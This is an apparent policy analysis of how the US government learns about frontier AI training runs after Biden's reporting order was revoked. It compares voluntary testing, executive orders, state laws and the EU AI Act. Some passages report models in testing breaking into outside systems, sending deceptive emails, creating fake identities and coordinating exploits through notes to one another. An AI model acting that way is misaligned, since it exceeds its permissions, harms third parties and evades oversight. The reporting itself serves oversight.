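The important case is Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released on 17 February 2025, four weeks after the revocation. Musk had announced in early January that its pretraining was complete and had used ten times as much computing power as Grok 2. Epoch AI put Grok 2 at about 3 × 10^25 operations, which would make Grok 3 about 3 × 10^26. This is consistent with the capacity of xAI's cluster in Memphis, whose 100,000 H100 chips would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in three months at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak. Even if Epoch AI's own figure is three times too high,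 Grok 3 crossed the reporting threshold while Biden's order was still in force.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 probably belongs with it. OpenAI released the model on 27 February 2025, five weeks after the revocation, and called it the company's largest yet, but gave no figure for its training. Given the model's size, OpenAI must have done much of the training before the revocation.

Counting finished models also understates how many companies had to report, because the order covered planned runs and clusters too. The companies most likely to have owed reports in 2024 were xAI, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, together with the cloud companies that hosted the largest clusters. The order didn't specify numerical precision, which mattered for xAI's cluster because its 100,000 H100s were about 1 percent below the threshold at 16 bits and at nearly double it at 8 bits. xAI's planned training run would have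 been reportable either way. If BIS's quarterly rule had been in force that autumn, xAI would have had to give notice of Grok 3 by 15 October 2024 at the latest. It is not public whether xAI told Commerce about the run under the survey.

More models have passed 10^26 since then, but nobody outside the companies can give an exact count because most leading developers no longer publish the necessary figures. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about ten such models by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Newer models do not always take more computation to train. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less than GPT-4.5.

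### The survey answers

Commerce presumably still holds the answers that companies gave in 2024. Neither of Trump's orders required it to return or destroy them, and federal records law restricts what an agency may destroy. The revocation did not end their confidentiality, which comes from section 705 rather than Biden's order. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

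The answers to BIS's January 2024 survey have lost much of their value. BIS sent the survey before xAI had built the cluster that trained Grok 3, and plans made that early reveal little about the models of 2026. Because the answers are so old, a company would find it hard to resist a new inquiry under section 705 by arguing that the government already has adequate data.

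## Federal knowledge of training runs since the revocation

As of 5 December 2026, no federal rule requires a company to tell the government when it plans or starts to train a large AI model. Officials see some models shortly before release, under agreements with the developers, and can read what companies publish under state law. Commerce could send another survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but it is not known to have sent one to AI developers since January 2024. Officials therefore know a fair amount about some finished models but much less about how companies train them.

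| What Section 4.2 covered | What federal agencies can learn now | What other governments receive |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Whatever a developer chooses to mention | Notice to the EU once a developer knows a model will pass 10^25 operations |
| Runs under way | Whatever a developer chooses to mention | Technical documentation, if the EU requests it |
| Ownership and security of weights | Published policies and voluntary cooperation | Published policies in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
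| Red-team results | Their own test results and companies' published summaries | The same summaries, plus reports to California on the risks of internal use |
| Large clusters | Public clues only | Nothing comparable |

Nothing has replaced the duty to report computing clusters. Building permits, power contracts and satellite images can reveal a large data centre and give a rough idea of how many chips it could hold, but they don't show whether those chips are training one model, training several, or answering customers' questions.

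Federal officials can offer to help companies secure their model weights, but a company that declines does not have to describe its defenses. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI. This work could include shared information and joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

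### Testing by agreement

The main civilian tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that succeeded Biden's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Commerce added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had by then renegotiated the two older agreements. Meta was not among the five companies. CAISI can test the five companies' models before and after release and do related research. The announced terms cover access to models and do not include notice of training runs.

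Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It works in stages:

- Agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
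- If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Section 3(c) prohibits using the order to create a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concluded that developers still control when they release a model. An earlier draft reportedly had a window of up to 90 days. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House withdrew that draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold US companies back against Chinese ones.

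Only the second stage could reveal a model before its developer has finished it. But the order defines covered models by their abilities, and a planned run has none to measure. Only cyber abilities count under that definition, so a model whose main danger was biological would not be covered.

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration has not published it. The fullest account, Nolan's (2026) *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials reportedly wanted models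 as close to launch-ready as possible, not early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training).

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that those from US companies were exempt. This gap is odd because a developer can delay or withdraw a closed model if a test goes badly, but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the public did not know which models it covered.

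Suppose Tern Labs decides in December 2026 to train a closed model with strong hacking abilities. Training is to run from 1 February to 30 April 2027, and trusted partners are to get the model on 1 September. BIS's draft rule would have required Tern to give notice of the run by 15 January. Under the 2026 framework, officials might first see the model on 2 August, more than six months later. Tern's engineers could have been using it for three months by then. If Tern planned to publish the weights, officials might not see the model before release.

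### The order and accord of 29 September

Trump signed another executive order on 29 September 2026, and six companies signed an accord with the White House the same day. The order does not require companies to report to the government on training, and the six companies did not promise to do so in the accord.

The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, Compton (2026) describes it as applying to federal agencies' official documents and communications.

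The accord has more to do with training. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to four layers of control, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them. None of these reports go to a federal agency. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirement.

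Vice President JD Vance presented this as a choice to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But if the companies keep their word, they will have regular written assessments of models in training, and BIS could not assume in 2024 that such records existed. Commerce could try to obtain them under section 705 if it could tie the request to national defense.

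### The June letter to Anthropic

The government showed in June 2026 that it could restrict access to a model without any standing duty to report. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, an export-control tool that imposes a licence requirement on one named company. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. They stayed off for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026).

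Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traced the letter to a tip from another US company, which had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and access their full hacking abilities. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5.

The letter's legal basis is contestable. Commerce relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown pointed out that BIS had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

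Reporting under Section 4.2 would not necessarily have revealed the problem sooner. Officials already knew of Mythos's hacking abilities, which Anthropic had announced in April, and a developer cannot report a bypass it hasn't found. Earlier notice would have been more useful for helping the government prepare. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained to Politico, in remarks quoted by PYMNTS, that the government had hired no experts and done no groundwork, and he called its approvals "almost vibes-based".

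### What California, New York and the EU receive

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which BIS's draft left open whether to count. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model.

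California's Office of Emergency Services also receives nonpublic information. Developers report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days, and the largest regularly send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office may pass incident reports to the federal government but does not have to.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), described the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It also concluded that California still had to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents.

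New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same two thresholds. Companies must send their reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and notify it of safety incidents within 72 hours. Federal officials can read whatever companies publish under either law, but neither state has to forward the rest. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

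European Union (EU) law comes closest to the old federal duty. Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed or will pass the threshold for "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US figure. The Commission can request technical documentation on the model's training. Developers must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

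Under the EU AI Act, an American company that intends to sell a model in Europe may have to notify the European Commission before it finishes training the model. The US government has no right to a copy of that notification, and the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators only under an agreement that keeps it confidential.

### Does review before release come too late?

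Supporters of a reporting duty argue that a test just before release reveals little about how a company trained a model, used it internally or guarded it against theft. Events in 2026 support their point about internal use. OpenAI's security researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to early May. According to an account that Nolan relayed, agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model began leaving one another notes at that time, and later shared partial exploits and divided up the work. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. A review that starts shortly before launch would come after such events.

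BIS's draft rule would have done only somewhat better, because it did not require companies to report incidents as they happened. BIS might have waited months to hear about the agents' notes. The Future of Life Institute's 2024 proposal that companies report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week fits these cases better than quarterly notices.

The same camp also objects that companies can stop cooperating. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part. No major developer visibly did so in 2026. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the letter to Anthropic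 had made the programme "voluntary" in name only.

I think Conner is right about the pressure, and it makes cooperation more dependable than the order's wording suggests.

But it depends on companies' fear of an export-control power that courts may strike down. Just Security pointed out that Executive Order 14409 cites no statute that could support a mandatory permit.

Defenders of voluntary testing answer that officials learn more by testing a model than by reading a developer's answers on a form. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, endorsed a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which developers would share models with materially new abilities with CAISI a few weeks before release. Ball has since joined OpenAI. The best evidence for their view comes from Britain, where in July the AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against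 real people and organisations while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These included sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub. A questionnaire is unlikely to have revealed them. However, the tests themselves led to these actions, because the institute had given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards.

However, testing and reporting provide different information. A tester can measure a model's hacking ability but cannot infer from the result who holds copies of the weights or what the company will train next.

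The James Madison Institute also warned that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool. The June letter weakens this as an argument against reporting, because the administration blocked a model under existing export law when it had no reporting scheme.

Fixed thresholds become outdated, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argued, and a count of operations would not have revealed the bypass that alarmed officials in June. The alternative also has a drawback, since companies under the 2026 framework reportedly had to apply a "state-of-the-art" test that nobody had clearly defined. California keeps a numerical compute threshold but has a state department recommend updates every year.

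The complaint that the reporting duties were burdensome has held up less well. A few hundred hours of paperwork a year is a small burden compared with having two leading models offline for 18 days. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Nolan that the Trump administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

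The Congressional Research Service noted that sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers under the voluntary scheme too. Access to an unreleased model is more valuable to a spy than a notice that a company plans to train one. Officials reportedly plan to keep submitted models in high-security environments and log all access, and they could protect written reports in the same way.

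### Proposals to restore a duty

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy nonprofit, published a plan that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). No agency has adopted it. Section 4.2 had no specific question about this use of AI, which matters more now because AI systems that do much of the research could speed up the development of their successors, leaving officials less time to react.

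Congress has several bills and drafts before it:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, said that AI governance should not sit "buried inside the national security apparatus".
- The AI Kill Switch Act is, in Conner's view, another early attempt to deal with frontier risks and the limits on executive power over models.
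- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, which is again too late to reveal a planned run.
- A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 outlines rules on transparency and security testing.

None of these is law as of 5 December 2026. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will die, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In November the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposed a committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research. The committee would have to draft and pass legislation before companies had to report anything.
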